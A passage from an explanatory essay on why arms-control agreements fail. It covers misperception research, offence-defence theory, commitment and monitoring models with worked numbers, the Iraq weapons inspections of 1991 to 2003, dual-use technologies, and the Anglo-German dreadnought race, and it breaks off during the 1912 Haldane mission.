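Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking*, used survey experiments in China and the United States to test whether imagining a rival's perspective corrects misperception. They found that the effect depended on what people already believed, and that it could push them in either direction. This makes sense if people imagine the rival's thoughts based on what they already believe about it. An American who thinks China is frightened may come to see an American missile deployment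 as a threat to China. Someone who thinks China wants to dominate Asia may only imagine that ambition more vividly, which would strengthen the belief the exercise was meant to correct. The participants were ordinary citizens, and officials who have dealt with the other government for years may respond differently.

Leaders who try to understand a rival may still misread it. Researchers can rarely check whether someone has understood a foreign leader's thinking correctly, and they have little evidence that trying harder improves accuracy. Abbe (2026), in *Perceiving a Competitor*, reviews behavioural research on the United States and China and warns against "mirror imaging", the assumption that a rival thinks as you do. She also identifies risks in using perspective taking and empathy to correct it. For example, an American planner who asks, "What would I do in Beijing's place?" may still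 rely on American assumptions to answer.

### Fear can grow with power

Some misperception may come from a country's position in the world. *The Damocles Delusion* presents evidence that people who feel powerful see more threats, because they judge danger more by instinct than by careful reasoning. The paper draws on experiments in the United States and China, a reanalysis of a survey of Russian elites, and the language of American foreign policy elites during the Cold War.

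These experiments can detect bias even if nobody knows what a rival wants. If two groups have the same information about a foreign country, and one sees it as more dangerous only because the researchers made that group feel powerful, at least one group's judgment does not follow from the evidence. The experiment cannot show whether the more fearful group is too afraid or the other is too relaxed. The elite surveys and texts come from a more relevant population, but they are harder to interpret because powerful states may in fact have more dangerous enemies.

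If the finding holds for leaders, the two explanations for failed talks become harder to separate. A state that builds weapons to feel safe might become more fearful as it grows stronger, even if its rival does nothing. In the theory of the security dilemma, arming frightens the other side, but here it would also frighten the state that arms. The paper also raises the possibility that leaders of rising states feel more fear than leaders of declining ones. A rising power might then refuse a limit out of fear, and its rival could easily mistake the refusal for ambition.

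### Surveys of both sides

Surveys that cover both countries can at least compare how each sees itself with how the other sees it. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) analysed surveys of elites and the public in the United States and China, and found large gaps between the two views of each country's basic traits. Yet people who thought their own country was exceptional did not necessarily think badly of the other. A considerable part of the Chinese population appeared to believe that China should not lead the world, or should lead it jointly with the United States. An American who assumed that nearly all Chinese people wanted to replace the United States would therefore have been wrong about the public in those years, but could still have been right about the Chinese government, which would negotiate any arms limit.

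Even the evidence on public beliefs about nuclear weapons is patchy. Kause et al. (2026) mapped the research on what people know, believe and feel about them, and found renewed interest but not yet a coherent research community. Much of the work still consists of scattered, one-off studies, so it is hard to tell whether a misreading found in one country or decade is common, or whether it has changed since the Cold War.

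## Why can restraint cost too much even without misperception?

A government can judge its rival correctly and still refuse to limit its own arms, because it could lose too much if the rival broke the deal. Jervis argued in his 1978 article that this fear of exploitation drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that could survive a rival's cheating can wait to see what the rival does, but one that a surprise attack could destroy has to act on the first ambiguous sign of danger.

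One of his examples is the American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had a large enough safety margin that even a Soviet lead would not endanger it. Supporters thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviets got the bomb first. The two sides could have agreed completely about Soviet aims and still disagreed about restraint.

Geography can have the same effect. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, as an island with stable politics, could wait for an aggressor to show his intentions before it acted. Austria had strong states all around it and would have been in grave danger by then. It therefore claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' internal affairs, and British leaders rejected the claim. Jervis argues that the two governments disagreed mainly because Austria was much more vulnerable.

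### Four situations

How much a state loses from a rival's cheating depends partly on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. The balance also affects arms races, because it changes how much each side must spend to offset its rival's new weapons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side has to add half as many guns as its rival has just added to feel as safe as before. If A buys 100 guns, B answers with 50 and A with 25, and the race dies out. If each side has to add one and a half times as many, B answers A's 100 guns with 150, A then buys 225, and the purchases keep growing.

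The balance also affects crises. If the side that strikes first will probably win, each government has to fear that the other, fearing the same thing, will attack. Two states that both want peace can then end up at war. If waiting behind strong defences is safer, neither has a reason to rush into an attack.

Jervis added a second variable, whether states can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. A fortress can't move, so a state that relies on fortresses poses little threat to others. When states can see the difference, those that only want security can recognise each other, and they get some warning of an attack because an aggressor must first build offensive weapons. They can also sign an obvious treaty, a ban on the weapons most useful for attack. Together, the two variables produce four situations.

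| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | A state can protect itself only by threatening others, and striking first is tempting | Arming still threatens others, but it adds more to a state's own safety than it takes from theirs |
| **States can tell them apart** | A state can choose arms that threaten nobody, but they may protect it poorly. Offensive arms give warning | A state can protect itself well without threatening anyone |

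Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came close to the most dangerous combination, in which attack has the advantage and offensive arms are hard to tell from defensive ones. Most of history has been nearer to the case where arms are just as hard to tell apart but defence has the advantage. This is because fortifications favour the defender, while the armies that support them can also advance.

Nuclear weapons reverse some of this. Hardly anyone thinks a state can defend its cities against them, but an attacker would face destruction in return. Both sides can therefore be safe at once and fairly cheaply, much as if defence had the advantage. Weapons that protect cities become threatening, because a state that no longer fears retaliation can attack. Jervis thought the safest arrangement would be for both superpowers to rely on missiles in submarines, which are little use for destroying the other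 side's submarines. This would work only if neither could hunt submarines effectively and neither took the idea of a limited nuclear war seriously.

An arms limit is easiest to keep when defence has the advantage and offensive weapons are easy to tell from defensive ones, but states that only want security have little need for a limit then. A limit would help them far more when attack has the advantage and the two kinds of weapon look alike, but a state that kept to it while its rival cheated could lose everything.

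### Is the balance measurable?

Jervis conceded that there is no simple way to determine whether offence or defence has the advantage. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, analysts first concluded that cheap anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had restored the strength of the defence. Closer study cast doubt on this, and five years later Jervis could not reach a firm judgment.

Individual weapons are also hard to classify as offensive or defensive. Tanks led the German breakthrough into France in 1940, but a well-placed French armoured reserve would have been the best way to cut it off. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which look purely defensive. At the disarmament talks between the wars, the Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga said a weapon was "either offensive or defensive according to which end of it you are looking at." The British foreign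 secretary, Sir John Simon, replied that there were clear cases on both sides even if nobody could draw a fine line. As Simon suggested, the delegates mostly agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an attacker, but they spent much of their time on such distinctions and the talks failed.

Some evidence also counts against the theory's main prediction, that wars are more common when attack has the advantage. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser 1997) cites a paper in which the political scientist James Fearon argues that, over broad historical periods, wars have been less common when attack had the advantage.

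Leaders may also misjudge the balance between attack and defence. Before 1914 most European decision-makers believed that attack had a large advantage on land, because of Bismarck's quick victories. When war came, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argued that if governments had known this beforehand, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. They judged the naval balance correctly, because they knew that mines, submarines and coastal fortifications would keep ships from attacking an enemy's harbours.

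This kind of error is hard to classify as either misperception or a structural incentive. The generals of 1914 could have understood each other's aims perfectly and still thought it fatal to move second, because they believed military technology favoured moving first. In fact, it favoured waiting. If talks fail for this reason, learning the rival's true aims or improving monitoring might not save them. The governments would need to learn which strategy the technology actually favours.

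### When should a security seeker compete?

Glaser draws advice for states from Jervis's account. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, he asks whether a build-up is a state's best way to achieve security and protect its other vital interests. If the state's circumstances require a build-up, arming is rational even though it might provoke a war. Otherwise, the state would do better to hold back, and the arms race results from bad policy.

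In Glaser's theory, whether a state should accept an arms limit depends on its power, on Jervis's two variables, and on what each side knows about the other's motives. A state should generally accept if it can defend itself adequately under the limit and thinks its rival may well be peaceful, because more arms would cost money and make a frightened rival more dangerous. If the limit would leave it open to conquest, or its rival is probably greedy, it may do better to compete.

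A greedy rival can also change what a security seeker wants. A security seeker has no need for a lead over a peaceful neighbour, but Glaser notes that it may want to expand at a greedy one's expense to make itself safer. Its preferences then change from those of game 1 to those of game 2. With the earlier payoffs, suppose a lead is worth 3 against a peaceful rival and 5 against a greedy one, while mutual restraint stays at 4. Once the state thinks its rival is more likely than not to be greedy, a lead is worth more than 4 on average. The state would then cheat on a limit even if it were certain that its rival would comply for the time being. Some game theorists object to letting payoffs vary with the type of rival, and Glaser accepts that a fuller treatment needs a game with several periods.

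A security seeker may also need offensive weapons to retake territory lost at the start of a war, deter an attack by threatening to counter-attack, or protect an ally. After the First World War, France promised to defend its allies in Eastern Europe, which it could do only by invading Germany. A ban on offensive weapons would have left France unable to keep those promises, but an army capable of invading Germany was a danger to Germany whatever France intended.

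None of this justifies assuming the worst. Jervis observed that governments tend to do so when they cannot infer a rival's motives from its forces. Glaser replied that this is illogical, because evidence that reveals nothing new should leave a government's estimate of those motives unchanged. Planning as if the rival were certainly hostile can produce needlessly provocative policies.

### Can a state know enough about its rival?

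In *Realists as Idealists*, the political scientist John Mearsheimer (2011) argues that Glaser's advice fails even if one accepts Glaser's own premises. He sets aside his doubts about whether the offence-defence balance is a useful concept and whether states can meaningfully signal their intentions. Glaser believes that great powers have often acted recklessly, as Imperial Germany, Imperial Japan and Nazi Germany did when they started wars that destroyed them. The first states to follow his advice would therefore face some rivals that might attack even when attacking made no sense. Such rivals are hard to deter, and allies may not arrive in time. Mearsheimer concludes that a rational state in this position should try to be much stronger than everyone else, and should even consider preventive war against a rising power.

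A state that took this advice would reject equal ceilings even if its current rivals looked peaceful. Mearsheimer concedes that its arming would probably make the reckless states feel more threatened and act more aggressively, so the policy could provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. The argument is also weaker where defence is strong, because even a reckless attack would probably fail, although repelling it could still mean heavy losses.

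Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argues more generally that states can't reach confident conclusions about each other's intentions, and he summarises the argument in *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, a 2015 brief for the journal International Security. Even in a democracy, only a handful of people know the plans for using force against a major rival, and they can lie about them. Knowing that a state seeks only security would not show that its intentions are peaceful, because it might plan to become secure by eliminating its rivals. Large arms cuts would reveal something about a state's intentions, but great powers rarely make them because they fear becoming vulnerable or looking weak. Even perfect knowledge of a rival's present plans would not reveal its future ones, since leaders, technology and alliances all change. Rosato considers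 this last problem by far the most serious.

He is probably right that states can't be certain of each other's intentions, but a state doesn't need certainty to accept a limit. As the earlier examples showed, the more a state would lose if its rival cheated, the more trust it needs, so doubts about intentions matter most where cheating would do the most damage. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues replied to Rosato in *Correspondence* (2015). Kydd's model of costly signals, described earlier, shows how a signal can raise trust enough for a deal without removing all doubt.

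In his later book, Rosato argues that mistrust persisted even between great powers that supposedly trusted each other, including Japan and the United States in the early interwar years and the superpowers at the end of the Cold War. But Japan and the United States signed the Washington Naval Treaty, and the superpowers signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. If he is right about the mistrust, it did not prevent either agreement.

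### Promises that nobody can rely on

A commitment problem arises when an agreement fails because one side will later have reason to break it and cannot credibly promise not to. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon asked why rational leaders fight when both would be better off with a settlement. One reason he gave was that leaders have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. Another was the commitment problem, which can remain even when neither side has private information.

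In an invented example, states A and B dispute a territory that yields 100 a year for two years. If they fight, the winner takes all the remaining yield and each side loses 20 to the war. A has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war this year but only a 30 per cent chance next year, because B is growing stronger. War now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120 to A. If they keep the peace, B can give A at most the whole 100 this year. Next year war would be worth only 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10 to A, so B need give it no more than that. A can therefore expect at most 110 from peace, so it attacks.

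Both would be better off if B gave A 100 this year and 30 next year. A would have 130 instead of 120, and B would have 70 instead of the 40 it can expect from war. B may sincerely promise the 30, but once it is stronger it will have no reason to give more than 10. Both sides know this in advance, so better information about B's aims or strength would not change the outcome.

Powell (2006) argued that the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, underlies preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks, and conflicts over things that affect future bargaining power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia at Munich. Weapons also affect future bargaining power. A limit that stopped B from growing stronger would remove A's reason to attack, but B would be tempted to break it. A limit that required A to disarm first could create the shift that A feared.

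### How quickly must cheating come to light?

States that expect to deal with each other for a long time have a partial solution, because each can threaten to arm if the other cheats. Whether the threat is enough depends on how long cheating can go undetected. Let *T* be the yearly payoff from cheating, *R* the payoff from mutual restraint and *P* the payoff when both arm. The discount factor δ is the value today of a payoff of 1 next year, so a government with a δ of 0.9 values next year's payoff at 90 per cent of this year's. δ is lower if leaders are impatient or expect to lose office soon.

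A state that always keeps the limit gets *R* every year, worth *R*/(1 − δ) in total. If it cheats and its rival finds out after *n* years, it gets *T* for *n* years and *P* from then on. That is worth

[*T*(1 − δⁿ) + *P*δⁿ]/(1 − δ).

Keeping the limit is at least as good when *R* ≥ *T* − δⁿ(*T* − *P*), which rearranges to

δⁿ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With the payoffs of game 2 (5, 4 and 2), the right-hand side is 1/3. The table gives the smallest discount factor that will sustain the limit and shows what happens if cheating becomes more rewarding.

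| Years before the rival finds out | Cheating worth 5 | Cheating worth 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

When cheating is worth 5, even a very short-sighted government will keep to a limit if its rival would detect cheating within a year. If detection would take ten years, the government will keep to the limit only if it values next year's payoff at 90 per cent or more of this year's. When cheating is worth 8, it needs to be that patient even if detection would take only four years.

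The calculation assumes that the victim can catch up once it discovers the cheating, so that the cheat's payoff falls to 2. If a few years' head start instead gave the cheat a permanent lead worth 4 or more a year, even a very patient government would gain by cheating, because it would never do worse than by keeping the limit. Long relationships therefore offer little protection against a weapon that could be decisive before anyone noticed it.

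A false alarm could also lead a government to carry out its threat to arm, ending a limit that both sides had kept. In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985) include imperfect intelligence and problems of interpretation among the sources of uncertainty that complicate efforts to slow arms races. A government could insist on stronger evidence before it retaliates, but that would give a real cheat more time. Jervis suggested dividing one large exchange into many small ones. If both sides scrap their weapons in ten stages, a side that cheats at any one stage gains little and puts the rest of the deal at risk.

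### Who gets the better deal?

Even states that could enforce a limit have to agree on its terms. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that almost every attempt at cooperation starts with this problem, because the parties prefer different versions of a treaty. He modelled cooperation as a bargain over terms, followed by a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the states enforce the agreement. A long future makes enforcement easier, as in the calculation above, but also gives each state more reason to hold out for better terms.

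Suppose a state can accept terms worth 4 a year now, or hold out for a year in the hope of getting 6. If the treaty must end three years from now, accepting is worth 12 and holding out is worth 12 at best, so the state gains nothing by waiting. If the treaty could last until ten years from now, accepting is worth 40. Holding out is worth 54 if the rival gives way, and 36 if it doesn't and the state then accepts the original terms. The gamble is worth taking if the rival is more than about 22 per cent likely to give way. The rival may reason in the same way, and then the arms race continues although both would have preferred either set of terms to no treaty.

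In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, Grieco (1988) presents the realist view that neoliberal scholars underestimate how much anarchy inhibits cooperation. Realists in this debate emphasise states' concern with relative gains, the worry that a partner will gain more from a deal and later use the difference against them. A state with that worry might never accept an unequal limit. A state that is only bargaining would eventually accept one but has to pretend it won't, so its rival may find it hard to tell which kind of state it is facing.

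Governments may also hide how much they want a limit. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, points out that seeming eager to negotiate invites a rival to demand concessions in other disputes. For example, the more Washington stresses the importance of its hotline to Beijing, the more useful it becomes for China to leave a call unanswered to show resolve. Pressure from other countries or international organisations can help, since neither rival then has to ask first. Weisiger thinks such pressure has limited effect while leaders see little danger in having no agreement, and he notes that Cold War leaders recognised that danger only after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

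## Why do states refuse inspections?

A government that means to keep an arms limit could prove it by letting the other side inspect its factories and bases. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) therefore argues that fear of cheating can't by itself explain why states so seldom agree on limits. Inspectors can't observe a leader's intentions, but if they would catch a violation at once, the other side would not need to trust the government.

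One explanation for why governments refuse inspections is that inspectors learn too much. A team that checks a military base for banned weapons may also learn how best to attack it. Monitoring strict enough to prove compliance may therefore expose the inspected state to attack or loss, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off. As a result, a government may turn inspectors away even if it has no banned weapons.

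### A deal without inspectors

In Coe and Vaynman's model, states A and B divide something worth 1 in each period, such as the income from a disputed territory. B can secretly try to arm. If it succeeds, A finds out immediately and has to give B a larger share from then on. A can go to war or build up its own arms to try to prevent this, but both are costly. Alternatively, the two states can agree that A will give B a larger share for as long as B does not arm.

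Suppose A can watch B only through national technical means, such as satellites, and through spies. A deal is then possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

Here δ is again the discount factor, but for one period instead of one year. Each attempt to arm costs B *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If B tries and fails, A detects the attempt with probability τ. *G* is B's gain from success, compared with what it would get if A caught and punished it. *S* is the surplus from the deal, the value both sides save by avoiding arming and conflict.

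The left-hand side is the most that A can threaten to take away from B, multiplied by the chance that A learns of B's attempt to cheat, either because the attempt succeeds or because A detects it. The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat.

Suppose, for illustration, that δ is 0.9, λ is 0.2, *k* is 0.2, *G* is 5 and *S* is 1. The temptation is then 0.9 × 0.2 × 5 − 0.2 = 0.7, and the value of the threat is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8τ) = 0.18 + 0.72τ. For the threat to at least match the temptation, τ must be at least 0.52/0.72, which means A needs about a 72 per cent chance of detecting an attempt in each period.

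A less ambitious limit needs less monitoring. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on nuclear weapons with a limit of a hundred. A few hidden bombs would change the balance of power much less under the limit than under the ban. If that lowered *G* from 5 to 4, a 47 per cent chance of detection would be enough.

### A deal with inspectors

Now suppose satellites and spies give A only a 40 per cent chance of detecting cheating by B. B could raise that chance by admitting inspectors. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned nothing of military use except whether B was cheating, some level of access would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

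That result depends on the assumption that periods are short, so that B is unlikely to finish arming before A can react. If λ were 0.3 in the example, the temptation would be 1.15, while the threat would be worth only 0.9 even with certain detection. A would learn of the cheating, but too often B would finish arming before A could respond.

When inspectors do learn other useful things, A may be tempted to use them in a war or an arms race. B may be tempted to expel the inspectors before A can do so, and then arm. A deal with inspectors must therefore meet the earlier condition, with *S* and *G* recalculated for a B that is open to inspection, and also a second one:

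1 + δ*W* + δ[λ*N* + (1 − λ)*C*] − *k* ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

*W* is what A can expect from a conflict while B is open to inspection. *N* is what B can expect once it has armed, and *C* is what it can expect without a deal. The 1 is the current period's income, which the two states divide before B can expel the inspectors. The right side is the total value of the income over all periods, which is 10 when δ is 0.9. If A's option to exploit the inspections and B's option to expel the inspectors are together worth too much, no division of the income can satisfy both states.

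In the same example, suppose that without a deal A and B would fight a conflict worth 7 to A and 2 to B. The conflict would destroy the remaining 1, which is the surplus *S*. An armed B could expect 7, so *G* is still 5. The second condition becomes 3.5 + 0.9*W* ≤ 10, so *W* can be at most 7.22. The deal collapses if inspections raise what A can expect from a conflict by more than 0.22.

Suppose also that any advantage inspections give A in a conflict is an equal loss to B. A will then concede less to B under a deal, which makes arming more tempting for B, so the required chance of detection rises above 72 per cent. The table compares two cases.

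| | Inspections reveal little else | Inspections reveal a lot else |
|---|---|---|
| A's gain in a conflict from each extra 10 percentage points of detection | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Lowest chance of detection that deters B from cheating | 77% | 83% |
| Highest chance of detection that is safe for B | 84% | 62% |
| Is a deal possible? | Yes, between 77% and 84% | No |

In the second case, no level of openness works, because any inspections strict enough to satisfy A would leave B too exposed to accept them. Neither state misreads the other's aims, so the obstacle is structural. In an extension of the model where both states can arm and inspect, Coe and Vaynman find that no deal is possible if the trade-off between detection and exposure is too severe for either state.

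The risk a state takes by admitting inspectors depends partly on what else they would see. Plants that make the nuclear material for bombs are large and few, and making the material is slow and hard to disguise. Turning it into a weapon is a smaller job that could be done at many military bases, where it might look like ordinary explosives testing. Coe and Vaynman use this difference to explain why the nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Access to those bases could have helped the United States choose targets.

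A neutral inspectorate could get around the problem by reporting only whether a state is complying. Both sides would have to trust it, however, and the inspected state would have to believe that its rival's spies could not infiltrate the inspectorate.

### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the United Nations Security Council banned it from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. Economic sanctions would depend on whether it cooperated with inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency and a new UN commission, UNSCOM. Saddam Hussein had his stocks destroyed that year, but he hid the extent of his past programmes and kept no records that could prove the destruction. The inspectors left in 1998 after repeated confrontations. The United States invaded in 2003 and found that the weapons no longer existed.

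Coe and Vaynman argue that no deal could have satisfied both sides. Iraq had been close to a nuclear weapon before the war and still had the experts to try again, so it was strongly tempted to cheat. Satellites and spies were not reliable enough to deter cheating. American intelligence had missed much of the nuclear programme before the war, and Iraq went on hiding most of its biological programme until Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, defected in 1995.

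Strict weapons inspections in Iraq would have put Saddam Hussein himself in danger. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Inspectors needed to search his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived there. They also needed to question the security organisation that had concealed the weapons programmes, and which supplied his bodyguards. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. In recordings that American forces later captured, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

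Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors could have proved that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, which some scholars doubt. They point out that an American-led team did so after the invasion, at modest cost. But that team could go almost anywhere because Saddam had already fallen. Its success shows that full access would have answered the question, but Saddam would not grant that access while in power because it would have left him vulnerable.

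### Misperception in Baghdad and Washington

American officials mostly took Iraq's obstruction as evidence that it was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman say that Washington was largely unaware of how much the inspections threatened Saddam, so misperception is part of their account. Their model leaves this misperception out by assuming that each side knows how much inspections would harm the other. It also assumes that the monitoring state may miss cheating but never makes the American error of 2003, which was to see cheating where there was none.

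Other scholars see misperception as the main cause. *Chronic Misperception and International Conflict* (Duelfer and Dyson, 2011) argues that neither the US nor the Iraqi government would have deliberately brought about the conflict between them if it had known the relevant facts about the other. Duelfer had been UNSCOM's deputy head, and after the invasion he and his team questioned the regime's top leaders.

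Saddam, too, misjudged what Washington knew. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2010), Baghdad made critical decisions about the inspectors in 1998 on the assumption that the United States knew its weapons were gone. Steve Coll's book *The Achilles Trap*, as described in *The Icarus Trap*, Joseph Stieb's review for War on the Rocks, explains that Saddam thought the CIA was all-powerful and could not believe it would get such a big question wrong. If he believed this, he had little reason to risk his security to prove that he had disarmed, and could easily see a demand for more access as a pretext. In fact, Washington lost almost all its knowledge of what was happening inside Iraq once the inspectors left.

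Iraq's earlier lies made its later admissions less useful. *Cheater's Dilemma*, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's study of the path to war, is named after this problem. When Iraq revealed more about its biological weapons in 1995, inspectors and American leaders became more convinced that it was hiding more.

A different explanation is that Saddam judged American policy fairly well. The UN resolution had tied sanctions to disarmament, but the first President Bush declared that the United States would not lift them while Saddam ruled, and President Clinton kept to that position. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter based partly on captured Iraqi records, argues that Saddam gradually stopped cooperating because he thought no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. As early as August 1991, he complained to advisers that he had given up his weapons and received "not even a piece of bread"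 in return.

The chapter treats this as a commitment problem on the American side, because Washington could not credibly promise to stop punishing Iraq if it complied. It finds that fear for the regime's survival became a stronger explanation after 1998, when the Clinton administration made its aim of removing Saddam clearer. Before then, his inner circle still discussed how to get the sanctions lifted, so Coe and Vaynman may give too much weight to the regime's fears in the early years.

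Stieb also doubts that misperception can explain American policy. Other governments misread Iraq in similar ways without demanding such complete proof of disarmament. He attributes the American demands to America's exceptional power, its ambitions and its domestic politics. He argues that the George W. Bush administration had decided to remove Saddam by the time inspectors returned in late 2002.

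A deal might have been no easier in the 1990s if each side had known the other's true aims. Washington would have learned that Iraq had disarmed, but also that Saddam planned, according to the later American investigation, to restart his weapons programmes once sanctions ended. Saddam would have learned that Washington did want him gone. Better satellites might have removed the need to search his palaces, but they would not have convinced him that sanctions would end. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war in 2003 without the trade-off between transparency and security. They are too confident, because they assume that Washington would have settled for a disarmed Saddam. Their theory is better at explaining why he kept inspectors out of particular buildings than why the war happened.

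### Which technologies are hardest to inspect?

Iraq's inspection problem came partly from its regime, but the technology itself can also make inspections harder to accept. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points out that nearly all military technology has civilian uses, yet states have managed to limit some of it. The paper uses two variables to explain why states have limited some technologies and not others.

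Whether a state refuses inspections depends partly on how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. The harder this is, the closer inspectors have to get. The difficulty depends on what the equipment looks like, how it is made, where it is deployed, and how quickly its owners could convert it to the other use. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but many military drones look the same as civilian ones.

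The other variable is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspections are riskier when a technology is widely used, because a visit to check one item can reveal much about others. An inspector looking for armed drones in a civilian factory might also learn how many unarmed military drones the factory could produce in a war, or how its best commercial power systems work.

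Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies. Some changed over time, so they counted 29 cases in all.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Best prospects for a limit | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and artillery. Limits rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **They are hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Limits usually need intrusive inspections | 5 cases, including cyber weapons, recent drones and space technology since 1970. Almost no limits |

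States can accept intrusive inspections of nuclear technology. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so satellites cannot show which. But nuclear sites are few and mostly isolated from other military activity, so an inspector learns little about the rest of a country's forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors for industrial espionage, but they did not mention any military risk outside the civilian nuclear programme. They also saw an advantage in showing Moscow that they were not secretly building a bomb.

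Anti-satellite weapons were hard to distinguish from other spacecraft, and inspections to tell them apart could expose secrets. By the 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. In talks that began in 1978, Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that it was not a weapon but struggled to prove it. Inspections might have helped, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that they could reveal too much about other American activities in space.

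Many scholars blame the failure of these talks on worsening relations between the superpowers. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the talks stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and that the same two governments signed a treaty on long-range missiles that June. This is useful evidence because the political climate was much the same for both negotiations. But Washington may still have wanted to keep its options in space open and found verification a convenient objection.

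The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement in the worst group. Vaynman and Volpe count it as support for their theory because it had serious verification problems, but it also shows that governments will sometimes sign a ban they cannot check.

Vaynman and Volpe have less evidence for the combination with the best prospects, which has only two cases. The missile case also has a competing explanation. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the missile limits of the 1970s, while Vaynman and Volpe stress that military missiles had come to look different from space rockets. Both changes made inspections less necessary, and they happened at about the same time. Vaynman and Volpe predict from their theory that AI will be among the hardest technologies to limit, but AI is not one of their cases.

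## Why did Britain and Germany fail to limit battleships before 1914?

Britain and Germany repeatedly discussed limiting battleships between 1907 and 1914 but failed to agree, even though battleships are much easier to monitor than secret weapons laboratories. A battleship takes two years or more to build and is hard to hide once launched.

Britain and Germany competed mainly in dreadnoughts, a new type of battleship and battlecruiser far more powerful than earlier warships. The naval historian John Maurer (2014) counts 29 launched by Britain and 17 by Germany between 1908 and 1912. Germany's naval budget nearly doubled and Britain's grew by more than 40 per cent.

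### What the German fleet was for

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, Germany's navy secretary, designed the fleet, and the Reichstag, the German parliament, approved it in laws of 1898 and 1900. According to *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (Bönker 2015), Tirpitz aimed for two German capital ships to every three British ones, which would give Germany a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea. He also wanted to use the fleet to pressure Britain into accepting Germany as an equal global empire.

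His reasoning is known as the risk theory. The Imperial Naval Office's draft memo *The "Risk Fleet"* (1900) argued that Germany could not attack British trade because Britain had far more overseas bases and ships. Germany therefore needed a battle fleet large enough to make Britain afraid to fight it. Suppose Britain has 15 ships and Germany 10, and they lose ships one for one in battle. Britain wins with five left, but a third navy with eight ships is now stronger. Britain would foresee this and make concessions rather than fight.

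Tirpitz's theory works only if the third navy is a likely enemy of Britain. By 1907 Japan had destroyed most of Russia's fleet, and Britain had settled its main colonial disputes with France and Russia, but Tirpitz kept building ships.

### Ships in exchange for neutrality

In 1906 Britain's Liberal government cut that year's programme from four dreadnoughts to three. It offered to build only two the next year if the 1907 peace conference at The Hague promised a general reduction, but Germany refused to discuss one. The opposition leader, Arthur Balfour, later complained in Parliament that Germany had expanded its shipyards while Britain nursed "empty hopes" (Hansard, 1909). In the same debate the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, said that Britain had raised mutual reductions more than once. He said Germany had formally replied that its programme depended only on its own needs and would stay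 the same whether Britain built a hundred dreadnoughts or none.

Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, who became German chancellor in 1909, was more willing to bargain. According to Wikipedia's *Haldane Mission*, he saw Tirpitz's programme as the main obstacle to an understanding with Britain. He wanted that understanding as protection against the Franco-Russian alliance, and ultimately sought a British promise of neutrality. Britain wanted naval cuts first, and the exchanges of the next two years produced no agreement.

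In February 1912 the British war secretary, Richard Haldane, visited Berlin to explore terms. Two businessmen, Albert Ballin in Germany and Sir Ernest Cassel in Britain, had helped arrange the visit. Bethmann Hollweg told the Reichstag that Haldane had no authority to make a binding agreement, according to a press report headed *Anglo-German Relations*. The Kaiser, Wilhelm II, thought fear of his fleet had brought the British to negotiate. If he was right, Germany might get better terms by building more ships.

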